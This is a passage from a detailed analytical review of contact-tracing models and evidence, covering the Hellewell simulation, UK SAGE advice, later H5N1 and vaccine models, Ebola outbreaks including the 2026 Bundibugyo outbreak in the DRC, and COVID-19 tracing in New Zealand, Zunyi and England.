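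Finally, they warned against judging tracing by the probability of control alone, because the model sets no limit on the capacity of health services. By one estimate, the United States would need 100,000 additional tracers to manage future epidemics. Gurdasani and Ziauddeen disagreed in *The uncertainties in modelling the COVID-19 pandemic*, arguing that models should be used to identify the best strategy and that governments should then build the capacity for it, as most countries had to do anyway.

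### How well the rerun holds up

The rerun's results are plausible given its assumptions. If delays vary in the same proportion as before and their median is one day, an untraced person infects about 1.1 others when 15% of transmission happens before symptoms, and about 1.4 when 30% does. Bringing R below 1 takes little tracing in the first case, but in the second tracers must find about 60% of contacts, which matches the upper end of the range that Gurdasani and Ziauddeen found.

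But the result depends on the same optimistic assumption as the original. With 45% of transmission before symptoms and an R0 of 2.5, even perfect isolation at the first symptom leaves R at about 1.1. Without quarantine, faster testing of people with symptoms therefore could not have guaranteed control. *Containment, Contact Tracing and Asymptomatic Transmission of Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* used a different branching process and also concluded that containment by tracing and isolation would be very difficult if many people without symptoms transmitted the disease.

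The 45% may be somewhat too high because it came from a place with active case-finding, which raises the measured share. Quarantine could also have prevented some of this transmission. The original paper by Hellewell and colleagues noted that testing contacts without symptoms would let health workers separate them earlier. Its simulations did not include this earlier separation, and the letter does not describe the rerun as including it.

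The evidence for a delay of one day was also weak. Gurdasani and Ziauddeen cited a model of Singapore that assumed a one-day delay, but the measured average there was three days. Their comparison between countries is suggestive but cannot isolate the effect of tracing because, as Hellewell, Funk and Eggo pointed out, South Korea had also closed schools and universities and used phone location data to enforce quarantine.

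### What the government's advisers used

Official documents allow a partial check of the claim that the simulation influenced the decision. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a committee of scientists and officials, advised the British government during the pandemic. *Sixth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus Covid 19* records that on 11 February the committee asked Public Health England, the agency then responsible for contact tracing, to develop criteria for when tracing would no longer be worthwhile. The published version of the simulation appeared more than two weeks later.

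Public Health England's answer, *Recommendations on the continuing use of case-identification / contact-tracing* (2020), is dated the next day. The agency's modellers wrote it with colleagues from Manchester and Cambridge, using a separate model. Based on experience with other diseases, they assumed that isolation and tracing prevented at least 30% of transmission from known cases. If the true figure was 30% and R0 was 2.5, R would be 1.75 at best, and the outbreak would grow however many tracers there were. In Hellewell and colleagues' baseline scenario, tracing 80% of contacts reduces transmission by roughly 70%.

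Public Health England recommended continuing contact tracing while most cases were travellers or people they had infected directly, and increasing capacity from 800 to 8,000 contacts a day. It advised ending tracing once most cases came from later generations of infection, or once the work exceeded the higher capacity. The agency expected missed cases to accumulate with each generation. If health services found 70% of cases, cases in its model grew slowly enough for the existing teams to manage. If they found 30%, which the agency thought more realistic, exponential growth would be firmly established within 30 to 40 days and would soon exceed the tracers' capacity.

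The documents differ on how long additional tracing capacity would last. In the February 12 paper, it lasts four weeks at an R0 of 1.5 and two weeks at an R0 of 3. Public Health England's *When to stop contact tracing* (2020), written for SAGE's meeting on 20 February, gives only five to seven days. A tenfold increase in capacity covers about 3.3 doublings of the workload, or ten days if cases double every three days. The estimate of five to seven days therefore implies that cases would double in about two days or less.

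The later note also proposed triggers for stopping contact tracing, including the first case found by family doctors or in intensive care with no link to an affected country or a known patient, and several chains of transmission reaching a third generation in the community. According to ITV News' *Widespread contact tracing of coronavirus patients was stopped* (2020), SAGE called the agency's plans to stop tracing "sensible". *SAGE 9 minutes* (2020) record that the committee also thought health services could already have missed individual cases.

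The documents therefore support Hellewell and colleagues on the main point. The criteria for stopping came from another team's model and from concerns about capacity and undetected spread. However, the documents do not rule out that the simulation had some influence. John Edmunds, a co-author of the paper, is on the attendance list in *SAGE 6 minutes* (2020) for the February 11 meeting and may have told the committee about the results, but the list does not record what he advised. Gurdasani and Ziauddeen showed that the decision was consistent with the paper's conclusion, but not that the paper caused it.

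Both sides were partly right about capacity. *SAGE 8 minutes* (2020) state that the agency could cope with five new cases a week, which meant isolating 800 contacts, and might be able to increase this to 50 cases and 8,000 contacts. According to the agency's papers, the 800 includes contacts of earlier cases who are still within 14 days of follow-up, and the five are imported cases, each of which may already have infected others.

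If each case has 20 contacts who are followed for two weeks, a capacity of 800 contacts at a time covers about 20 new cases a week in total. Many of the simulated outbreaks that ended had peaked at 25 to 100 cases a week. Britain therefore could not have run the simulated programme with the tracers it had in February. A tenfold expansion to 8,000 contacts, which its own agency considered reasonable, might have been enough, because it would have covered about 200 cases a week. This holds only if the outbreak starts from a few dozen known cases at most and Hellewell and colleagues' favourable assumptions are right.

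### What later models changed

The simulation code was developed from a model of Ebola vaccination and is available as a public software package, *ringbp* (Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues, 2026). Users can now add quarantine, let isolated people infect a few others, and set the share of transmission that occurs before symptoms to any value, according to the documentation by epiforecasts, the group that maintains the package. These options address some of the main weaknesses of the 2020 version.

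Two studies from 2025 used related models for other diseases. *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations* (Avkan, Gokool and colleagues) studied bird flu, which does not yet spread steadily between people. *Quantifying the impact of a broadly protective sarbecovirus vaccine* (Whittaker, Barnsley and colleagues) extended the 2020 framework to a future virus related to those that cause SARS and COVID-19. The table compares their assumptions.

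| | Hellewell and colleagues | Avkan and colleagues | Whittaker and colleagues, COVID-like virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission before symptoms | Under 1%, 15% or 30% | Possible for one day | 35% |
| Infections without symptoms | 0% or 10% | 40% at baseline | 15% |
| Contacts traced | 0% to 100% | 40% at baseline | 47% |
| When traced contacts separate from others | At first symptoms | At first symptoms | 4 days after exposure, on average |
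| Untraced people with symptoms | All isolate after a delay | None isolate | 90% isolate, after 4 days on average |
| Transmission prevented after isolation | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| Measure of success | No new infections in weeks 12 to 16, fewer than 5,000 cases | Smaller average outbreak | Fewer than 10,000 infections |

Avkan and colleagues asked British people who work with birds, mostly poultry farmers, how many people they had met in the last day. The 197 people with usable answers reported 4.6 contacts on average. The model starts with one person who has caught the virus from a bird, and uses values of R0 from 0 to 1.1. The highest value is close to an estimate of 1.14 from clusters of infection within families.

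At an R0 of 1.1, outbreaks averaged 41 cases without control (95% confidence interval 37 to 46) and 7 cases with tracing and isolation (6 to 8). These averages come from 9,000 simulations for each set of values. More than three quarters of outbreaks had ten or fewer cases even without control, so the average depends heavily on a few large ones. The largest outbreak without control had 5,705 cases, and the largest with control had fewer than 1,000.

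These weak measures have a large effect because R starts only slightly above 1. Under the simulation's rules, they lower it from 1.1 to about 0.96, which is enough to turn growth into decline. The reduction is small because only 60% of infected people develop symptoms and tracers find only 40% of contacts. At most 24% of the people infected by a symptomatic case therefore isolate, and nobody infected by a silent case does. The same measures would do little against a virus with an R0 of 2.5. They also worked less well when the simulated share of silent infections was higher, and nobody knows the true share for H5N1.

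The model's R0 may not be exactly the average number of people each case infects, so its results relating R0 to outbreak size call for some caution. With an R0 below 0.2, no simulated person infected anyone. In an ordinary branching process with an R0 of 0.1, a small share of cases would still infect somebody, and 9,000 simulations would include many such cases. The model calculates infections by multiplying a person's contacts by a fixed probability, so it may round small results down to zero.

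Whittaker and colleagues simulated whether a vaccine that existed before an outbreak could help to contain it through ring vaccination, in which health workers vaccinate the contacts of each known case. They compared two imaginary viruses. The first resembles SARS, with 12 days between generations and no transmission from people without symptoms. The second resembles COVID-19, with 6.75 days between generations and the values in the table. The simulated vaccine reached 80% of the contacts of people with symptoms two days after health workers identified the case. It prevented 35% of infections and made vaccinated people who still caught the virus 35% less infectious.

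The result depended on how quickly the vaccine began to protect people. For the SARS-like virus, a vaccine that worked within a week contained every simulated outbreak with an R0 of up to 1.5, even without isolation or quarantine, but one that took two weeks contained fewer than 1%. For the COVID-like virus, vaccination contained outbreaks only if protection began within two days and R0 was no higher than 1.5, or 2 with isolation and quarantine. Vaccination did not contain outbreaks when protection took as long as a generation of infections, because by then many contacts had already passed the virus on.

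Vaccinating everyone who lived near a hospital patient with the virus gave a similar contrast between the two viruses. It contained outbreaks of the SARS-like virus with an R0 below 2, or below 2.5 with quarantine. In this part of the study, 95% of people infected with the SARS-like virus went to hospital, but only 5% of those with the COVID-like virus did. Vaccination could therefore contain the COVID-like virus only if surveillance was sensitive enough to react to very few hospital cases, and the R0 again had to be below 2.

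Weaker isolation is an important change from the 2020 model. For the COVID-like virus, about 45% of transmission comes from people without symptoms, including those who never develop any. If everyone with symptoms isolated immediately and perfectly, R would fall below 1 for any R0 up to about 2.2. If isolation prevented only 65% of transmission from isolated people, the limit would be about 1.6. For the SARS-like virus, the limit with the same imperfect isolation would be 2.9. Delays in isolating people lower these limits, and quarantining contacts raises them.

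Each percentage in the vaccine study comes from 100 simulations, so chance can shift it by as much as ten points. Whittaker and colleagues also note that their model leaves out households. The omission makes quarantine look more effective than it is. It probably makes vaccination look less effective than it is, because household members share contacts, so a given stock of vaccine protects more of the people at risk.

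## Ebola outbreaks that were and were not contained

Ebola outbreaks have ranged in size from a single imported case to more than 28,000 cases. Ebola should be easier to contain than COVID-19 because people do not infect others until they have symptoms (World Health Organization [WHO], 2026), so the pre-symptomatic share θ is close to zero. With an R0 of 1.8, health services need to prevent only about 45% of transmission to stop an outbreak from growing, and isolating people at their first symptoms could in principle prevent nearly all transmission.

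Tracers can also often find Ebola contacts before they fall ill, because symptoms begin 2 to 21 days after infection and a generation lasts about 15 days. They may not need to quarantine these contacts. If they check each one daily for 21 days and isolate anyone who develops a fever, the delay between symptoms and isolation is about a day. Most patients also become too ill to carry on with normal life, which makes them easier to find than people with mild COVID-19.

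### What undoes the advantage

The first symptoms of Ebola are fever, tiredness, muscle pain, headache and a sore throat. Where malaria is common, a doctor who has not heard of Ebola cases nearby has little reason to test for Ebola, and the undiagnosed patient can infect nurses and other patients. Severe illness helps containment only if the hospital recognises the disease, because patients arrive on a crowded ward when they are most infectious.

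Isolating living patients also doesn't prevent transmission from those who die at home, because their bodies remain infectious. In Evans and colleagues' model, an unsafe burial can cause more infections than the patient did while alive.

Families who fear treatment centres may hide patients and leave names off contact lists, and fighting can prevent tracers from visiting listed contacts. Mistrust and conflict therefore lower both the detection fraction and the traced fraction.

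### Nigeria in 2014

On 20 July 2014, a traveller from Liberia who was already ill with Ebola landed in Lagos, a city of 21 million people. He went to a private hospital. Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues (2014), in *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak*, estimate that he potentially exposed 72 people there and at the airport. Doctors first treated him for malaria, then suspected Ebola and isolated him when he did not improve. The health ministry and its partners set up an emergency centre on 23 July, and the patient died two days later.

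Tracers eventually followed 899 contacts in Lagos, Port Harcourt and Enugu (Fawole, Dalhat and colleagues, 2017, *Contact tracing following outbreak of Ebola virus disease in urban settings*). One contact left Lagos for Port Harcourt while tracers were supposed to be monitoring him. A doctor treated him there in a hotel, caught the disease and died, and health officials learned of the new cluster only afterwards. *Epidemiological profile of the Ebola virus disease outbreak in Nigeria, July-September 2014* reports 16 cases in Lagos and 4 in Port Harcourt. Nigeria was declared free of Ebola three months after the traveller who brought it arrived.

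Fasina and colleagues reconstructed the chains of infection in *Transmission dynamics and control of Ebola virus disease outbreak in Nigeria*, published in October 2014. The traveller infected 12 people, those 12 infected five, and those five infected two. The average number of infections per case fell from 12 to about 0.4.

Althaus and colleagues fitted a transmission model to the same outbreak in *Ebola virus disease outbreak in Nigeria* (2015). They estimated that the traveller infected 9.0 people (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 15.6) and that R fell below 1 15 days after his arrival (11 to 21). Fifteen days is about one generation of transmission, so the outbreak came under control around the time the people he had infected were becoming infectious.

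The fall from 12 infections per case to 0.4 probably overstates the effect of the response. A very ill patient in a hospital that does not yet suspect Ebola can infect unusually many people, and the next cases would probably have infected fewer even without any control measures. At an average of 1.8 infections each, the 12 people would have infected about 22 others instead of five.

The outbreak is still unlikely to have ended by luck. If each of the 12 had a 0.41 risk of starting a major outbreak, as in Evans and colleagues' model, the probability that all their chains of transmission would die out without control would be about 0.2%.

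Nigeria combined isolation and contact tracing with other measures, so one outbreak is not enough to show which mattered most. In *Nigerian response to the 2014 Ebola viral disease outbreak*, Oleribe, Crossey and Taylor-Robinson (2015) credit public education, emergency centres and a training programme whose epidemiologists had already worked on outbreaks of other diseases.

### Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone

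Ebola had been spreading in Guinea since December 2013 when laboratories identified it in March 2014. Liberia confirmed its first cases at the end of March and then found very few for several weeks, until more infections arrived from across the border in late May. Sierra Leone confirmed its first case on 25 May, when the disease was already spreading in its border districts. More than 11,000 people died in the three countries.

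Contact tracing in Liberia reached only a small share of cases. Swanson and colleagues examined 25,830 contact records from six counties for their 2018 paper, *Contact tracing performance during the Ebola epidemic in Liberia, 2014–2015*. Tracers followed 88% of the listed contacts to the end of the monitoring period, but they started tracing for only 26.7% of cases and detected only 3.6% of new cases.

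Even if none of those traced cases had infected anyone, tracing at that level would have lowered R by only about 3.6%. Treatment beds, safer burials and changes in behaviour probably did much more to end the epidemic in Liberia. However, the figure is an average over more than a year, and tracing improved over time. Tracing may have mattered more towards the end, when few chains of transmission were left.

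In *Chains of transmission and control of Ebola virus disease in Conakry, Guinea, in 2014* (2015), Faye and colleagues placed 152 of 193 cases from Guinea's capital and two neighbouring areas in chains of infection. In March 2014, patients who were not health workers infected 2.3 people on average: 1.4 in the community, 0.4 in hospitals and 0.5 at funerals. Infection control from April onwards cut the averages for hospitals and funerals to below 0.1 each.

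That alone would have left R at about 1.5, still enough for an epidemic. Patients who went to hospital came to infect half as many people in the community as before, but those who stayed at home infected no fewer. Safe burials and protected hospitals were therefore not enough to contain the disease without finding more of the people who were ill at home.

### Estimating R from contact lists

A contact list can also show whether an outbreak is growing. Browne, Gulbudak and Webb derived a formula for this in *Modeling contact tracing in outbreaks with application to Ebola*, published in 2015. Let s be the share of reported cases who were already on a contact list. Let u be the average number of infected contacts that tracers find for each reported case who was not on a list, and t the same average for each case who was. Then

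R = u(1 − s)/s + t

This formula is the average from the section on contact tracing, rewritten. If tracers find a share ρ of everyone's infected contacts, then s = ρ, u = ρb and t = ρa, where b and a are the average numbers of people infected by untraced and traced cases. The formula becomes R = (1 − ρ)b + ρa. The form with u, t and s is more useful because tracers can count all three directly, whereas nobody can count the infections that tracers miss.

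Suppose tracers find 0.3 infected contacts for each untraced case and 0.1 for each traced case. If 60% of new cases were already on a contact list, R is 0.3. If only 20% were, R is 1.3. Finding few infected contacts is therefore reassuring only if most new cases were already on a list.

The formula holds if health services either learn of every case or monitor traced contacts so well that those contacts infect nobody. Health services rarely achieve either in a large epidemic.

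### A forecast for Liberia

*Ebola Cases and Health System Demand in Liberia*, by Drake and colleagues, used a branching process with several types of case to project the Liberian epidemic. The model distinguished hospital infections from community infections and allowed hospital capacity, burial practices and behaviour to change over time. The team kept only sets of plausible parameter values that could reproduce the observed course of the epidemic.

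With data up to mid-October 2014, it was unclear from the model whether the planned number of beds would be enough to contain the epidemic, even if 99% of patients were hospitalised. Adding data from October and November greatly narrowed the range of possible outcomes. The updated model predicted near-elimination between March and June 2015 if 85% of patients were hospitalised, but if only 70% were, R would stay just below 1.

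Liberia buried the last known patient of the main epidemic on 28 March 2015 and was first declared free of Ebola in May, within the predicted period. But the forecast depended on a hospitalisation rate that nobody could know in advance, and it became precise only after transmission had fallen. In October, when governments most needed to know how many beds to build, they could not use it to judge whether containment was likely.

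### The 2026 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo

The largest Ebola outbreak since then began in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Its cause is Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the virus that caused the West African epidemic. On 5 May 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in Ituri province, where four health workers had died within four days. A laboratory in the provincial capital tested 20 samples with the standard Ebola test, and all were negative. The testing platform used in earlier outbreaks cannot detect Bundibugyo virus (Taipei Times, 2026). The national laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus on 15 May.

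By then there were 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths. WHO (2026) described a "four-week detection gap" after the first known patient fell ill, but the dates it gives, 25 April and 14 May, are only 19 days apart. The true delay was longer, since that patient was probably not the first. Reuters' *Ebola likely circulating in Congo for 2 months* (2026) quotes a later WHO estimate that the outbreak had started two months before, or about four generations of transmission.

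With so many cases, the outbreak had almost no chance of dying out on its own. At Evans and colleagues' risk of 0.41 per case, the chains of infection from even ten independent cases would all die out only about 0.5% of the time. Contact tracing was also far behind from the start. Health workers had listed only 65 contacts, about one for every four suspected cases, and several of those contacts fell ill and died before anyone could isolate them.

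Follow-up of listed contacts then improved considerably, but the share of new cases who had been listed as contacts stayed low. The table combines figures from WHO (2026) for May, WHO's notice of 8 June, *Notes from the Field* by Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues (2026) for July, WHO's *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) for August, and The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026) for November.

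| Date in 2026 | Listed contacts followed up | New cases who were already on a list |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May (Ituri only) | 21% | No figure |
| 6 June | 50% | No figure |
| 12 July | No figure | 15–20% |
| 17–23 August | 82–86% | No figure |
| Mid-November | 82% | Under 20% |

The target is for more than 90% of new cases to already be on a contact list. As in Liberia, a high follow-up rate was little evidence of control because the lists left out most infected people. If at most 20% of cases come from the lists and those cases infect no one, R is below 1 only if the other cases infect fewer than 1.25 people each on average. In July, a WHO official told Reuters that the true outbreak could be two to four times larger than the official count (*Congo Ebola outbreak still spreading largely undetected, WHO official says*, 2026). The formula for estimating R from contact lists is therefore unreliable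 here.

Kabasele and colleagues report other gaps in August. Confirmed cases had an average of 10.6 named contacts, about half the target. Fifty-nine percent of confirmed deaths occurred outside a treatment unit, and about half of the affected health zones had no safe burial team. Some treatment units were over capacity even though more than a third of beds nationwide were free. That month, WHO reported clashes and attacks on health services, and an armed group announced restrictions on travel to and from affected areas.

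Burials had improved by November. Almost 90% of registered deaths were followed by a safe burial, according to a joint statement by the agencies involved, published in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), but this figure excludes unregistered deaths. According to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), 452 of the 720 deaths reported in the three weeks to 17 November happened in communities, so most deaths were still occurring outside treatment centres.

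Some places brought the disease under control. In Mongbwalu, reported cases fell from 223 to 50 between two successive three-week periods in July and August. Over the same periods, cases rose from 9 to 47 in Wamba, in another province. The joint statement describes Mongbwalu and four other early centres of the outbreak as controlled, but by then the disease had spread to 67 health zones.

Nationally, reported cases fell from about 590 a week in early August to about 480 a week between 20 October and 17 November, based on totals from WHO and Pan-African News Wire's *Ebola Disease Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026). Assuming a generation of 15 days, R was about 0.96. At this rate, weekly cases would take more than eight months to halve. Even this slow decline is uncertain, because health services may have missed more cases as time went on. In Bunia, for example, reported deaths rose by 30%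 in August while reported cases fell by 7%. By 1 December, the outbreak had infected more than 12,000 people and killed more than 6,000, according to AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026).

### Cases exported from the same outbreak

Travellers carried the virus to other countries, which contained it without an approved vaccine against it. Uganda's first known patient entered hospital on 11 May and died on 14 May, a day before the laboratory result. Uganda nevertheless had only 20 confirmed cases. Capital FM's *WHO declares Uganda Ebola-free after 42 days without new case* (2026) reports that 15 of these people caught the disease in the DRC and five in Uganda. Each confirmed case therefore led to an average of 0.25 known infections there. The outbreak officially ended on 27 August.

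Kenya confirmed an imported case on 6 October and had nine cases two weeks later. The other eight patients were all known contacts of the first. In Nigeria, a traveller tested positive on 20 October, and none of her contacts is known to have caught the disease. By 17 November, both countries had begun the 42-day countdown to declaring their outbreaks over. France also had one imported case, and WHO (2026) reports no onward transmission from it.

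The table compares how many contacts health workers listed per case. The Ugandan figure uses the 826 contacts that WHO (2026) counted by 18 June.

| Outbreak | Cases | Contacts listed per case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, 2014 | 20 | 45 | Ended after three months |
| Uganda, 2026 | 20 | 41 | Ended after 15 weeks |
| Nigeria, 2026 | 1 | 62 | No further cases by mid-November |
| DRC, August 2026 | 5,458 | 10.6 | Not contained |

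Long contact lists may partly result from having few cases, since a team with one patient can spend days finding everyone that patient met. Many exported cases also reached city hospitals, where staff already knew of the outbreak and war did not stop tracers from working. The contrast with the DRC therefore shows that the virus could be contained, but not that longer lists would have been enough to contain it there.

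Some of these results are stronger evidence than others that control worked. At the 0.41 risk, a single imported case has a 59% chance of leading to no major outbreak even without a response, so the results in France and Nigeria in 2026 could easily have been luck. Uganda's result is much stronger evidence, because the chains from 15 independent arrivals would all die out by chance less than 0.1% of the time. However, some of the arrivals may have been linked, and patients who go straight to hospital probably infect fewer people than the model assumes.

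### Separating vaccination from tracing

Vaccination complicates the comparison between outbreaks. The licensed vaccine Ervebo protects against the more common Zaire species of Ebola virus, but no vaccine is approved against Bundibugyo virus. Two small outbreaks in the DRC show that containment is possible with or without a vaccine. In 2012, a Bundibugyo outbreak of 59 cases ended without one, 101 days after it was declared. In 2025, an outbreak of the Zaire species in Kasai province had 64 cases and ended after 88 days. Health workers used Ervebo alongside isolation and tracing, and the first known patient had died only ten days before the outbreak was declared.

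The two outbreaks differed in many other ways, so the similar totals do not show that the vaccine made no difference. A vaccine does not guarantee containment, however. Health workers used Ervebo from the first weeks of the 2018–2020 outbreak in the eastern DRC, but 2,287 people died.

A randomised trial in Guinea separated the effect of vaccination from that of contact tracing more cleanly. Henao-Restrepo and colleagues published the final results in 2017, in *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease*. For each new case, the trial teams listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, then vaccinated this ring of people either immediately or 21 days later, at random. From the tenth day onwards, there were no Ebola cases among people who had been vaccinated immediately, compared with 16 in the rings that had to wait. Health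 workers monitored contacts in both groups, so tracing cannot explain the difference.

The vaccine takes about ten days to protect people, and those infected shortly before vaccination can still fall ill. Tracing and isolation have to prevent them from infecting others. Ring vaccination also depends on the same contact lists as tracing, so it misses undetected chains of transmission and people whom patients do not name.

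In the DRC in 2026, researchers began testing the vaccine Ervebo against Bundibugyo virus in October. allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026) reports that a vaccine designed for that virus was first used in the trial on 30 November. Reported cases in Mongbwalu and several other early centres of the outbreak had already fallen sharply by August, so neither vaccine can explain that decline. The remaining explanations are isolation, contact tracing, safer burials and changes in behaviour, or a fall in the share of cases detected.

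## How contact tracing performed against COVID-19

In early models of COVID-19, tracers had to find 70–90% of contacts with minimal delay, according to *Using a household-structured branching process to analyse contact tracing*. Official statistics rarely show whether a country met this standard, because they usually give the share of known contacts whom tracers reached, which excludes anyone the patient forgot or never knew.

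### New Zealand in 2020

New Zealand eliminated community transmission in June 2020, and its records are unusually detailed. In *Successful contact tracing systems for COVID-19 rely on effective quarantine and isolation*, James, Plank and colleagues (2021) examined 93 people who fell ill between 8 April and 8 May and had not recently been abroad. In the distribution they fitted to the records, the time from first symptoms to isolation has a mean of 2.2 days and a median of about 1.2 days. The median is much lower than in the short-delay scenario of Hellewell and colleagues' simulation, and close to the one-day median in Gurdasani and Ziauddeen's rerun.

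New Zealand achieved this without unusually fast testing. People whom tracers had not already found took a test about 2.7 days after falling ill and got the result a day later, for a total of 3.7 days, compared with an average of 2.9 days for people with symptoms in Belgium. Many New Zealanders stopped meeting others before they took a test. A strict stay-at-home order was in force at the time, so isolation was probably a small change for most of them.

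For 81 of the 93 people, investigators could name at least one person who might have infected them. Between 56% and 72% of the 81 were in quarantine or isolation within four days of their infector. The range is wide because 37 of them had more than one possible infector. From these figures and their model, James and colleagues infer that isolation and tracing together lowered R by 30–45%.

A reduction of that size would not have ended the epidemic by itself, because with an R0 of 2.5 it leaves R between about 1.4 and 1.75. Other measures had to prevent roughly 27–43% of the remaining transmission, and New Zealand had the stay-at-home order and a border closed to almost everyone except citizens and residents. The order also made tracing easier, since people who stay at home have few contacts to name. James and colleagues warn that an outbreak without such restrictions would put tracers under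 much greater strain.

James and colleagues also tested which statistics a health service should use to judge its own tracing. The time between the infector's isolation and the contact's isolation or quarantine was more reliable than the share of cases who were in quarantine before their symptoms began. In the model, that share falls when isolation becomes more effective, because the infections that remain happened early, and those contacts are the hardest to reach before they fall ill. A health ministry that relied on this share could conclude that its programme was failing when it was improving. James and colleagues suggest that at least 80% of cases should be isolated or quarantined within four days of their infector's isolation, a level that New Zealand did not reach even while it was eliminating the virus.

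### Tracing time and the quality of quarantine

The New Zealand model varies the share of contacts traced, the average time from a positive result to the call to a contact, and the proportion of transmission that quarantine and isolation prevent. It assumes that 35% of transmission from people who develop symptoms happens before symptoms begin.

When tracing took more than five days on average, R was about the same as with no tracing, whatever share of contacts the tracers found. By then, most infected contacts had already fallen ill and isolated on their own. James and colleagues therefore advise slow programmes to reach the easiest contacts sooner rather than look for more contacts. Tracers can find household members in minutes but may need days to find a stranger from a restaurant, so speed and coverage can conflict.

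Fast tracing is also of limited use if people do not stay at home. In the model, instant tracing followed by quarantine that prevented half of transmission was no better than tracing that took two to three days followed by perfect quarantine. Tracing half of contacts with perfect quarantine and isolation was substantially better than tracing all of them when both measures were only half effective. Everyone with symptoms eventually isolates in this model, so better isolation also reduces transmission from people the tracers miss.

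Isolation and tracing lowered R by at most 60%, which is just enough to stop growth at an R0 of 2.5. With imperfect quarantine or slower tracing, the reduction was around 40%. Both figures depend on the assumption that everyone with symptoms eventually gets tested.

### A cluster in Zunyi

Zunyi, a Chinese city of 6.6 million people, had a much smaller outbreak in October 2021. A resident returned from a trip on 17 October and tested positive the next day through the city's routine testing of people arriving from high-risk areas. By then the resident had played mahjong in a room of 25 people, whose average age was 74, and infected about eight of them. Health workers quickly traced and quarantined the close contacts, and the city also held three rounds of mass testing between 23 and 27 October. The outbreak ended with 12 known cases.

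Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of contact tracing and nucleic acid testing on the COVID-19 outbreak*, simulated this cluster with a branching process based on the one by Hellewell and colleagues. They added vaccination and mass testing, and let traced contacts isolate immediately. They took an R0 of 5 from other research. With 76% vaccine coverage and 59% effectiveness, vaccination prevented about 45% of infections, which lowers R to about 2.75. Tracing and testing had to prevent almost two thirds of the remaining transmission to bring R below 1.

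In 20,000 simulations, the outbreak exceeded 20 cases 8.8% of the time, 50 cases 1.1% and 100 cases 0.1%. The actual total of 12 was therefore an ordinary result under the model's assumptions. The start date of mass testing made little difference to these probabilities, as long as tracing worked well. When tracers found fewer contacts, testing had to start earlier.

This is weaker evidence for tracing than it seems. Feng and colleagues assumed that tracers found 90% of contacts, reasoning that tracing finds almost everyone in such a concentrated outbreak. They also started every simulation with eight infections by the first case. The simulations produced about ten potential infections before the first case was confirmed, close to the 11 further cases that occurred, but most of that agreement came from this starting point. Other combinations of assumptions also lead to a small outbreak. With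 mass testing, and assuming that vaccination prevented 60% of infections, the simulated risk of exceeding 20 cases stayed below 8.8% even without contact tracing.

Contacts were also easy to trace in Zunyi. Health workers found the first case within a day of that person's arrival, and most of the people infected had sat in one room. The wider wave, which began with two tourists in another province, reached 25 cities in 12 days and caused more than 300 cases. A study of one city where the outbreak ended quickly cannot show how often the same response would have worked in the other cities.

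### Test and Trace in the United Kingdom

England's national tracing programme, NHS Test and Trace, began in May 2020, when the virus was already widespread. Davis and colleagues estimated that a well-run programme could reduce R by 15%, but this requires good public cooperation. The health department itself estimated that NHS Test and Trace reduced R by only 2–5%.

Much of the gap comes from infections the programme never detected. Only one in five people with symptoms asked for a test. If half of infected people develop symptoms, as Davis and colleagues assume, the programme would find about 10% of infections this way. If tracers then reached everyone those people infected, and quarantine prevented half of these contacts' onward transmission, R would fall by about 5%, the upper end of the official estimate. The programme probably found more than 10% of infections, because some people took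 tests for other reasons, but tracers also missed many contacts.

In Davis and colleagues' simulations, finding more contacts had little effect when cooperation was as low as surveys suggested. The low-adherence scenario used what people said they had done when they were ill or asked to isolate, while the high-adherence scenario used what people said they would do, which tends to overstate adherence. The estimate of 15% may therefore be optimistic even for a programme run without mistakes. It is lower than the reductions in the New Zealand model partly because everyone with symptoms is tested in that model.

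Even a small cut in R can prevent many infections if it lasts. With a generation of five days, lowering R by 2–5% for three months leaves 30–60% fewer infections in the final generation, if nothing else changes. This makes it less surprising that researchers found a large effect for the NHS contact-tracing app. *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions* reports two estimates by Wymant and colleagues for England and Wales in the last three months of 2020:

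| Method | Cases averted | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical estimate | 594,000 (317,000 to 914,000) | 8,700 (4,700 to 13,500) |
| Model | 284,000 (108,000 to 450,000) | 4,200 (1,600 to 6,600) |

The methods' estimates differ by a factor of two. The statistical estimate may overstate the app's effect, because people in places where many installed it may also have been more careful in other ways.

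The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on the programme in November 2026, in its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*. According to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*, the inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, concluded that early efforts to contain the virus were "doomed to fail" because the system could handle only a small number of cases. She said a lack of tests, equipment and laboratory capacity led to the decision to stop community testing and tracing in March 2020.

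The inquiry also called the later, expanded system "extremely effective", which is hard to reconcile with a 2–5% reduction in R unless the phrase refers to the number of people the system could test and call. The inquiry's findings on adherence are consistent with the models. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry* reports that the inquiry found too little financial and practical support had made it harder for people to isolate. Large-scale tracing was also disruptive. In one week, about 4.5 million adults, or 7% of the adult population, were self-isolating, and many of them could not work.

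### The spreadsheet error of autumn 2020

The best causal evidence on contact tracing comes from a spreadsheet error that delayed the tracing of nearly 16,000 cases in England. Areas with better tracing usually also differ in wealth, trust or the severity of their outbreaks. Here, a technical fault determined which cases were delayed, and the same general distancing rules applied whether or not a case was delayed. This makes the comparison closer to an experiment than ordinary comparisons between areas.

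Fetzer and Graeber compared areas of England by how many cases in each were traced late because of the error. Areas with more late-traced cases went on to have more infections and deaths. If the number of late-traced cases in an area was unrelated to how fast its epidemic was about to grow, the delay in tracing caused the difference.

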